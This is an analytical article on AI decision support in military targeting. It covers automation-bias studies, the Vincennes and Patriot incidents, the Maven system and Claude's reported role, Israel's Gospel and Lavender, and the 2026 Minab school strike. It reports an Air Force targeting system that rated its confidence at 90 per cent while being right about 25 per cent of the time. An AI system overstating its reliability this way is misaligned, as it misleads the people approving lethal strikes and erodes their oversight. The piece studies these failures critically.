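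Feedback probably mattered too. Practice had shown the cadets that they were fairly good at the task, so they had some reason to trust their own judgement over an unfamiliar adviser's. Holbrook's participants never learnt how good they or the robot were. But Shaw and Nave's third experiment shows that feedback doesn't eliminate overreliance on a machine.

Their participants could have checked everything with a little arithmetic, so uncertainty about the facts cannot explain why they gave way so often. A better explanation is that checking took effort and the chatbot had already given them an answer. Many of them also had no answer of their own to defend when they read the chatbot's.

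A picture could prove that someone who deferred to a robot about a symbol was wrong, but it could not settle the moral dilemma of how many soldiers should die to save a civilian. Good evidence on the screen would therefore protect an approver much better against a mistaken identification than against a recommendation based on a weighing of lives that she would not endorse on reflection.

The commander's software gives its answer first, she seldom learns whether it was right, and checking takes time. Each of the less encouraging experiments shares at least one of these conditions. The low rates at West Point come from the study with the most favourable conditions of the four.

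### The *Vincennes* and the Patriots

Unlike the participants in these experiments, air-defence crews make decisions that can kill people. Two well-known sets of accidents show these crews failing in nearly opposite ways. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also uses Army and Navy air-defence incidents as a case study.

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* puts the death toll at 290. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iranian warplanes also used, was flying towards the ship and did not answer its warnings. The captain had less than five minutes to decide.

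The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and displays the data to the crew, was working properly. In his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that its sensor data was accurate. The airliner was climbing, but when it was 12 to 15 miles away, a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Three others believed this too, though perhaps not independently. The investigators never found a satisfactory explanation for the error.

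The crew had already labelled the plane an F-14 fighter. A crew member had queried its transponder, which identifies an aircraft, and received a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The reply may have come from another aircraft, because he had pointed the equipment at the airfield and its setting did not move with the airliner as it flew away. One officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label.

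The official record contradicts Kahn and colleagues, who treat the case as algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. But Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and that this was left to human judgement. The crew therefore had no correct identification to reject. They misread correct data about the plane's altitude and seem to have accepted a misleading signal about what it was.

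Crowe doubted that these errors changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the plane would have stayed in the category "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would probably have acted the same way. If so, the decision depended less on the evidence than on a default of treating unknown aircraft as enemies and having only a few minutes to disprove it. But Crowe was not a detached judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that he had initially told the public the plane was diving.

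He also recommended looking at whether the crew's large display could show directly that an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending". Correct data are of limited use to a frightened person who has only seconds to interpret them.

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, units using the American Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait in March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 in April. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that three airmen died. In a third incident, a Patriot system wrongly tracked an American F-16, and its pilot fired on the Patriot's radar.

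Patriot's computers sort whatever the radar detects and display their conclusions to the crew as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. This time the conclusions were wrong, and the crew did not correct them. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, conducted the official inquiry. SpaceNews reported from the board's summary that the military had let the systems do too much by themselves and that the troops should have had a larger part in choosing targets. The board also found that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed poorly, and that nobody could combine the Patriot radar's data with data from other sensors.

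Official accounts of the Tornado's loss differ on what was to blame. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and said the Patriot crew had fired under the existing rules, in what they took to be self-defence. The British defence minister, as reported in The Register (2004), also mentioned the failed identification signal, but added that the American troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that might have helped them recognise the aircraft.

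The crews' heavy reliance on technology may have been automation bias. But a crew needs other information to overrule an icon, and these crews had little. The Army had also not kept them in practice at using what they had. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

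If the crew followed the rules, the fault also lies partly with whoever wrote them. Kahn and colleagues argue that, in decision support generally, when procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation and not from a bias in the person at the screen. The Defense Science Board seems to have thought that the Pentagon had been slow to act. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled nobody had properly fixed it.

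The board nevertheless called Patriot a substantial success, because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Crews who doubted every icon might have missed some of those missiles. Teaching crews to trust their displays less might have saved the Tornado, but would have been poor advice aboard the *Vincennes*, where the display showed the airliner's height correctly.

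## How a target reaches the person who approves it

The *Vincennes* and Patriot crews had to judge aircraft on their displays. A commander who approves strikes on ground targets usually sees only a small selection of possible targets. Software and staff have already picked these out of a huge amount of data, located them and described them.

The best-documented example of such software is the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to find targets and plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes Maven as a decision-support system. Maven also passes work from analysts to the people who choose targets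 and then to the units that fire, so it affects how staff work as well as what they see.

### Following the truck through Maven

Suppose the commander's truck drives into a city that American forces are watching through Maven. The truck is hypothetical, but public descriptions and demonstrations of Maven show roughly what would happen to it.

Maven first puts data from many sources on a single map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute, in 2024 it drew on 179 sources for US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Such sources can include drone video, radar and intercepted communications. People decide which sources to connect and where to fly the drones. The map leaves out anything that no sensor or database recorded. If a truck belongs to a bakery and nobody has connected a list of local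 businesses, the later steps will go ahead without that fact unless someone thinks to look for it.

Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in pictures, then search the satellite images and video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the label. She could also look at the vehicles without boxes, but the software is meant to save her from doing so, and probably nobody considers most of them any further. The way a label appears can also affect what she notices. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, describes early trials in Somalia. The team had to choose whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, and a blob might cover whatever was on the person's shoulder.

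If the analyst thinks the truck is worth attacking, she can nominate it quickly. *Kill Chain*, Kevin Baker's essay for Artificial Bureaucracy based on product demonstrations and training material, says that three clicks turn a point on the map into a formal detection. The truck then moves across the screen through a series of columns, one for each stage of the decision. American policy still requires a person to select every target, and these clicks may well count as the selection. After that, the staff consider what to do about this truck rather than which of the city's vehicles matter.

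Next, the software lists the aircraft and other weapons that could hit the truck and ranks them by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, adds that it accounts for stocks of each weapon and its past performance on similar targets. An officer picks from the list. In these descriptions, every option on the list is a way of striking the truck. Someone would have to think of alternatives, such as watching it for another hour or stopping it at a checkpoint. War on the Rocks calls this sort of narrowing a "triage trap" because it determines which options a commander sees.

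Baker writes that the system then sends the package to an officer for approval or moves it straight to execution, depending on who is using it. If the package reaches the commander, she can still refuse, ask for more surveillance or consult a lawyer. But she cannot compare the truck with vehicles that nobody nominated, and she may not have the same evidence as the analyst. Probasco notes that Maven can restrict data and change the display according to a user's role or security clearance. There are good reasons to protect secrets this way, but it could leave the approver with the analyst's conclusion and not the evidence behind it.

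Planned targets take a longer route. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out six steps, as described by Shashank Joshi of The Economist:

1. A commander asks for targeting options for a particular scenario.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places not to strike.
3. A specialist matches the targets with available weapons.
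4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for the units that will carry it out.

Many people check a planned target, but their checks help only if they are independent of one another. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, CIA analysts had a street address for a Yugoslav government supply office but no coordinates. They worked out a location from three outdated maps, and the resulting strike hit the Chinese embassy and killed three journalists. Baker cites Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer, who found that each review of the target had relied on the one before. The file looked as well checked as hundreds of others. Software did not cause that error. A shared display could make such errors more common if everyone reads the same label, or rarer if it shows a newer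 map next to the old one.

### What Claude reportedly does

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to the government's classified networks, and Claude has since supplied Maven's language-model features. Accounts differ on what Claude did in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

| Account | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* | Assessed intelligence, identified targets and simulated battles |
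| Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (CNN) | Sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders |
| Military Times | Ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications |
| Defense One | Helped other parts of Maven work together, without directly recommending targets |
| Artificial Bureaucracy | Summarised documents and answered questions, but did not detect targets or match weapons to them |

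Part of the disagreement may be about what it means to find a target. Computer vision would find the truck in the drone video, and Maven was doing this long before it had a language model. But CSIS cites a former Maven official who said language models can take in thousands of these detections and look for patterns over time. A model that did this might describe the truck as one of the three most urgent things in the city. The commander might never have heard of the truck without the language model, even though the model didn't detect it. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), Manson takes a middle position, saying that the language models were not finding targets through computer vision but were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision.

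The public evidence doesn't establish whether Claude ranked targets in Iran. If it did, Defense One's description of Claude as an optional add-on would be right about the engineering but would understate its influence on the person who approves the targets. Agents that plan their own steps could have even more influence.

### How accurate the detections are

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 per cent. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan managed 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

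A system can also badly overstate its own reliability. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting system, separate from Maven, rated its confidence at 90 per cent but was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions. An approver who saw only the confidence figure would have had good reason to trust the system.

These numbers are old for software that developers update constantly. CSIS says that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no newer accuracy rate. The numbers are also hard to apply to a strike. A rate of 60 per cent could mean that the software missed 40 of every 100 enemy tanks, leaving them in place. It could also mean that 40 of every 100 boxes it drew were around something else, so that an approver can be shown a tractor as a target. Recognising an object is also only part of the job, because even a perfect detector would draw the same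 box around the truck whether it carried rockets or bread.

### A thousand targets in a day

American officials have confirmed that they used AI against Iran but have said little about how. In a video released on 11 March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he added, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He did not name the tools. In April he said that humans were always in the loop, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions".

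Press accounts, largely from unnamed sources, go further. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report in which three people familiar with Maven said it was helping to find targets and set priorities in real time. The Post also reported that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates. Cooper's predecessor, the retired general Michael Kurilla, said on the record that CENTCOM had built a system for attacking more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, and that Cooper was using it against Iran.

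American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). AI's contribution is less clear. CSIS calls the total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Cooper described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain unless he was measuring something other than targets. Manson told Hendrix that the total was not necessarily due to AI.

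A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one about every 86 seconds, as War on the Rocks points out, but that average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target. Staff had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, and several people may have been approving strikes at once. If ten people had split the approvals evenly, each would have had about 14 minutes per target.

GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. If ten approvers split those 5,000 targets and worked around the clock, they would have less than three minutes for each. Manson says that commanders may still make the final decision, but that the ability to cross-check what reaches them is eroding.

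### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's forces also used Maven against Iran, according to five people cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In Gaza they had used their own systems, including the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings to bomb. An analyst decides whether to forward each proposal. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said it produced 100 targets a day, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year. A former intelligence officer called it a "mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation.

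After Israel's 2021 war in Gaza, a review by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the Gospel's data included examples of what analysts had accepted as targets but not of what they had rejected, because the army had discarded those. The system therefore had little data for learning to recognize a harmless building.

Lavender proposes people as targets. Software of this kind typically scores how likely someone is to belong to an armed group, and a person sets the score at which someone becomes a possible target. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which uses an invented case to explain real technology, shows how much can depend on this threshold. A man called Christo scores seven out of ten, partly because of whom he phones and who follows him on social media. The army in the story treats seven and above as the enemy, so an analyst gets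 three minutes to review the evidence against him. If the threshold had been eight, the software would not have classed him as an enemy fighter.

Abraham (2024) reported in *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the AI system of that name had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. An extract in Longreads (2024) says that early in the war the army allowed officers to adopt the system's lists without checking why people were on them or examining the underlying intelligence. One source said that staff were often a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that he was male. They did this even though the army knew that the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

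Checking that the target is male can catch some mistakes, such as a woman using a phone that belonged to a fighter, but not the most important one here, which is a man whom the software has wrongly linked to Hamas. The officers said the list had at one point included as many as 37,000 men. At that size, a 10 per cent error rate would mean 3,700 men were wrongly listed, though that rate came from a sample and may not hold for the whole list.

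The Israeli army rejected this account. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to check independently that each target was lawful. The army's statement and the officers' testimony may partly be about different things. The rules don't prove that busy officers carried out the checks, and what the anonymous officers described may not be true of every unit.

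Later reporting has also challenged the first accounts. In a footnote to their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin and call the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike "likely incorrect". They say the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence human commanders accepted, in other words Israel's rules of engagement. A footnote is weak evidence against testimony about particular units, but it is a good reason not to treat 20 seconds as an established average.

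The dispute over the 20 seconds matters less than it seems, because in both accounts people above the approver had already made much of the decision. If Abraham is right, senior officers accepted a known error rate and decided that staff need not examine the reasons. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders chose the confidence level the system had to reach.

### What a reviewer adds

A hypothetical example shows how much a reviewer can contribute. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. A reviewer approves 99 per cent of the right ones and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, which comes to about 940 right targets and 40 wrong ones. Her review reduces the share of targets that are wrong from 5 per cent to about 4.1 per cent.

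One measure of the reviewer's contribution is her approval rate for right targets minus her approval rate for wrong ones, which is 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19. A reviewer who rubber-stamped every target would score 0, because the two rates would be equal. One who approved every right target and no wrong ones would score 1.

| Reviewer | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong | Contribution |
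|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | 950 (100%) | 50 (100%) | 5.0% | 0 |
| The reviewer above | About 940 (99%) | 40 (80%) | 4.1% | 0.19 |
| Refuses a fifth at random | 760 (80%) | 40 (80%) | 5.0% | 0 |
| A much better reviewer | About 902 (95%) | 10 (20%) | 1.1% | 0.75 |

The random reviewer turns down 200 nominations and the first reviewer only about 20, but the random reviewer contributes nothing, much like the loan officer who reversed scores at random. Armed forces often cannot calculate a reviewer's contribution, because they would have to find out afterwards which targets were wrong, including those the reviewer refused.

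Whoever sets the staffing and the deadline largely decides how carefully each nomination can be reviewed. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 1,000 nominations in about 5.6 hours. At 30 minutes each, the same person would need 500 hours, and an army that wanted to finish in a day would need about 63 people, each working an eight-hour shift. If it assigned only one person for one shift, she would have about 29 seconds for each nomination.

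Even 500 hours would not help if the 50 wrong targets looked the same as the others on her screen.

### Thresholds, civilian harm and tempo

In the same invented example, decisions made before the review can matter more than the reviewer. Suppose a commander raises the threshold for nominating a target, so that the software proposes 700 targets instead of 1,000, and only 14 are wrong. A reviewer who approved everything would then let through 14 wrong targets, compared with the 40 that got past the first reviewer. But 264 genuine targets would no longer appear on the list. A commander may think this worthwhile or may fear what those targets will do if they survive. The choice affects every nomination, and the reviewer may not know about it.

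Limits on civilian deaths can matter just as much. Suppose 300 of the correctly identified targets in the original list each have two bystanders close enough to be killed. If the rules allow two civilian deaths for that kind of target, the reviewer will approve almost all of these strikes, and nearly 600 bystanders will die. If the rules allow only one, she should refuse all 300. The error rate would not include any of the deaths under the higher limit, because every strike would have hit its intended target.

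Such policies were central to the reporting from Gaza. Abraham described a permissive policy on casualties. An official involved in earlier operations said Israeli forces had previously not bombed the homes of junior Hamas members, but believed they now bombed members' homes regardless of rank. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when suspects returned home, often to their families. A reviewer might correctly confirm that a man was a Hamas fighter but have no say in the decision to attack him in his family's home.

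Tempo, the pace at which a force carries out strikes, is also partly a choice. If the number of nominations doubles and everything else stays the same, 80 wrong targets get through instead of 40. The reviewer would probably also make more mistakes, since she would have half as long to check each nomination. Demand for targets can lower standards even without AI. During the Kosovo war, General Wesley Clark demanded 2,000 targets. Baker writes that this made it easy to justify a link between almost any target and the Yugoslav government.

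Some officers see the time people take as an obstacle. In a book published in English under a pen name in 2021, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, proposed a machine that would generate thousands of targets during a war. AllSides' *Lavender* (2024) quotes him as saying that the machine would remove a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

But slower approval can catch mistakes. Baker cites a study by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe of the air operations centre that ran strikes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American officers led some shifts and British officers led others. The British worked under tighter rules and reconsidered the risks before approving a strike. Fyfe found no friendly-fire incidents and no significant harm to civilians on the British-led shifts. The slower pace may not explain this record, since the shifts may have handled different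 missions and the tighter rules may have mattered more. But people were in the loop on every shift, so their presence alone cannot explain the difference.

Commanders do not decide everything, because an attentive approver can refuse a target that meets every rule. This matters because a threshold is only as reliable as the scores it applies to. The approver can also apply criteria that the scores leave out. Under British doctrine, as War on the Rocks describes it, a legal adviser says whether a strike "could" lawfully go ahead and a policy adviser says whether it "should", since a lawful strike might, for example, ruin ceasefire talks. An approver with 20 seconds is unlikely to consider in any depth whether a lawful strike should go ahead.

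### The case for these systems

Before Maven, staff moved information by hand between eight or nine systems. Probasco describes the manual process, from collecting the data to granting permission, as full of inefficiencies and opportunities for error. A tired officer can copy a coordinate wrongly or miss a message. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software does most of the gathering, staff could spend more time on analysis, such as checking whether a truck belongs to a bakery.

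Software can also detect what people miss. In an early success in Somalia, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had noticed. The same ability could reveal a child beside a target in time to stop a strike. Human analysts misidentified about one object in six in the tests that Bloomberg reported, so going back to them alone would not remove error. A system that matched their judgements on easy cases and flagged doubtful ones for them to check could well do better than software or analysts alone.

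Users can also correct the software. Probasco reports that when changing weather made a Maven algorithm less accurate during its development, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. They could do this because the developers were nearby and the exercises gave them results to compare with the software's output.

There is stronger evidence that AI saves labour in targeting than that it improves decisions. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and that many regard as the most efficient in American military history. But efficiency is a poor measure of whether the targets were right. Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting during that war, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, and none killed the intended person.

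An army that saves this much labour can assign the spare people to difficult cases or use the new capacity to attack more targets. Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. With 20 people sharing the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

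## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of about 80,000 people in southern Iran. Classes were in session, and more than 150 people died, most of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Unnamed American officials say that the site went through Maven before people approved the strike, so the case shows that both software and reviewers can miss a wrong target.

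### What is official and what is not

The US government has said little. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reports that the defence secretary announced a formal investigation on 13 March, led by a general from outside CENTCOM. The Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reports that in June senators tried to withhold his travel money until the Pentagon handed over the results. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources who said in October that the defence secretary's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the midterms at the earliest. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 27 November, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026).

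Most of what is known about events inside the military therefore comes from anonymous sources. CNN spoke to three of them for a report in July, which *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises. In September Bloomberg published interviews with officials directly involved in the inquiry. The Los Angeles Times also ran the article, as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The CNN and Bloomberg reports agree on several points, but they may share some sources.

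A UN fact-finding mission on Iran also published its findings in September. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal conviction requires. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* gives the mission's main conclusions.

| Question | US government | UN mission | Unnamed officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did American forces hit the school? | It has not accepted responsibility, though the head of CENTCOM linked the hit to an American attack | Reasonable grounds to believe so | Yes, and some Pentagon staff knew within hours |
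| What was the building? | The head of CENTCOM said the school was on an active missile base | A clearly identifiable civilian building, with no evidence of military use | A school that the targeting database still listed as a Revolutionary Guard site |
| Why did the strike go ahead? | Still under investigation | The US relied on intelligence that a senior commander was there, and did not verify it adequately | Old intelligence, rushed planning, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI |

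Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, made both statements in the table to Congress. ABC Color reports the first, and Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş* reports the second. His remark about a missile base may refer to the wider site, in which case it conflicts less with the UN's finding about the building.

The officials' account does not mention the senior commander in the UN's account. Both accounts could be right if someone reported that a commander was at a facility already on the target list. That report would have been a second claim to check, and no one has said publicly where it came from.

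President Trump at first suggested that Iran had hit the school itself. But Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. In July, Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. A CNN source quoted in Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* said military officials "knew within days how the mistake happened".

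### How many people died

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to 182. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* compares the figures from Iranian state media and Amnesty International. Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran* traces the UN mission's figure to Minab's prosecutor. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organisation, gave a higher total in March. Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime* reports the figure used by the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk.

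| Who gave the figure | Total dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| International Commission of Jurists, March | At least 175 | No separate figure |
| Volker Türk | 168 | No separate figure |
| Associated Press, June | More than 165 | No separate figure |
| Minab's prosecutor, April, and Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

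The most detailed figure is 156, which ABC Color breaks down into 73 boys and 47 girls who were pupils, 26 staff members, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Some sources give 168 as the total and others give it as the number of children alone, so somebody may have confused the two.

The US government had not confirmed any figure when Hegseth announced the inquiry. At the time, the journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News that all the figures came from the Iranian regime, and asked what 65 boys would have been doing in a girls' school. The school taught both boys and girls. Her complaint about the source of the figures has some merit, because even the UN mission relied on the prosecutor's count.

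### How the school stayed on the target list

The first error was an old label that classified the site in American records as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in a single compound, and the label may well have been right at the time. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis which found that a wall separated them by 2016, and Bloomberg judged that the building work was complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website. This is the best-supported part of the account because outsiders can check all of it.

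At least one American analyst noticed the changes. According to unnamed officials, the analyst recorded them as early as 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. As a result, the observation did not reach the people who needed it for more than six years.

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and analysts rushed to update the records of thousands of sites. IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*, drawing on CNN, reports that they started with mobile missile sites and aircraft, which threatened American forces directly. Fixed sites came later, and many records were over ten years old when the bombing began. Updating records in this order makes sense if the main worry is that a target has moved, but the use of a fixed site can also change, as when a building becomes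 a school.

The military's main targeting database and the AI-based platform due to replace it both flagged intelligence on Iranian targets as old and needing to be checked again before use. CNN's three sources said that senior commanders approved targets anyway. Two of the sources said that they did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

Staff entered the site into Maven along with other possible targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. The officials in the inquiry have not said publicly whether the software ranked the site highly or staff chose it themselves. Preparing such lists took hours in past conflicts, and Maven reduced much of the work to minutes.

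Some CENTCOM personnel also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it is not clear why. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government was mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract.

Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Hegseth's cuts had left CENTCOM with one civilian-harm specialist instead of ten, and someone had also decided not to involve the teams in planning. Their reviews were not compulsory but had become routine. Reviewers would have mapped the civilian surroundings and looked for less dangerous ways to attack. It is unclear whether they would have spotted the school.

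Other people should have looked at the file too. Former military officials describe the usual process in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Military lawyers scrutinise CENTCOM's standing target list, and reviewers check the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who notices an anomaly can request a computer-vision comparison of older and newer images of the site. Nobody has established whether anyone asked for one before the Minab strike, and a reviewer with only the old record might have seen no anomaly.

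### One warning ignored and another that never came

The staff who trusted intelligence because Maven had not flagged it as old made an error of omission, like the commander who let the unmarked truck pass. The commanders who approved targets despite the database warnings made almost the opposite error by overriding software that was right. That looks like algorithm aversion, although CNN's sources attribute it to haste rather than distrust.

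Both mistakes could have happened, since different people were using different systems. The database warnings may also not have appeared in Maven, leaving its users unaware that anyone had questioned the records. The public accounts do not settle this. Either way, "overreliance on AI" is an incomplete description, because commanders who had followed the databases' advice would have had the site checked.

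### Four accounts of what was to blame

In March, Albergotti reported that former officials blamed humans, not AI. They said analysts had missed changes in the images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge, likewise told Military Times that the missiles had almost certainly flown to the coordinates they were given.

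This usefully corrected early suggestions that Claude had chosen the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that no published account shows that any AI system independently decided to attack it. But the former officials spoke four months before CNN reported the ignored warnings, and six months before officials in the inquiry described what some staff had expected of Maven. Better software could have found the school, but that does not show that relying on the existing software was harmless.

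The officials in the inquiry blamed a series of smaller failures, including too much reliance on AI. A Guardian article, summarised in Gândul's *AI nu a fost responsabil pentru atacul asupra școlii din Iran*, argues that the attention on Claude distracted people from Maven and from a process that the military had sped up until critical checks dropped out.

Palantir denies responsibility for the data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but nothing public contradicts it if "at fault" means that the software did not work as designed. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. The help that some staff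 had counted on was therefore technically possible, but in February Maven apparently did not provide it, or did not provide it well enough.

David Petraeus, a retired general and former director of the CIA, gave the fourth account in October. He called the strike "a human judgement" that AI had helped with, and said, "That was not the machine making the decision, I believe." NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* reports that he said this while arguing for military missions carried out by highly precise AI. His "I believe" suggests that he was giving an opinion, not reporting the inquiry's findings.

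All four accounts can be true if each is read narrowly. People created the false record and failed to correct it, some staff trusted Maven to do a job it was not designed for, the software otherwise worked as intended, and a person gave the final approval. "Humans, not AI" contradicts the inquiry's officials only if it means that relying on software made no difference. Petraeus's claim is well supported if he means that a person authorised the strike, but he may be wrong if he means that a person judged whether the building was still military, because nobody has publicly described anyone making that judgement before the strike.

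### Whether the approver would have decided differently

On 12 March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Confirmation that a human had done so would not prove much, since an officer could have verified the target by reading the same outdated record. It would be more informative to know what the approver would have done if the recommendation or the evidence had been reversed.

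If reversing the recommendation means leaving the site off the list, the approver would almost certainly not have ordered the strike. Nothing suggests that anyone would otherwise have singled out the building, and the experts Albergotti consulted said the military would have removed it from the list had anyone identified it as a school. The warnings to check the intelligence again were a weaker form of contrary advice, and commanders went ahead despite them. But a warning attached to many records at once is easy to dismiss, and a specific message not to strike this building might have stopped them.

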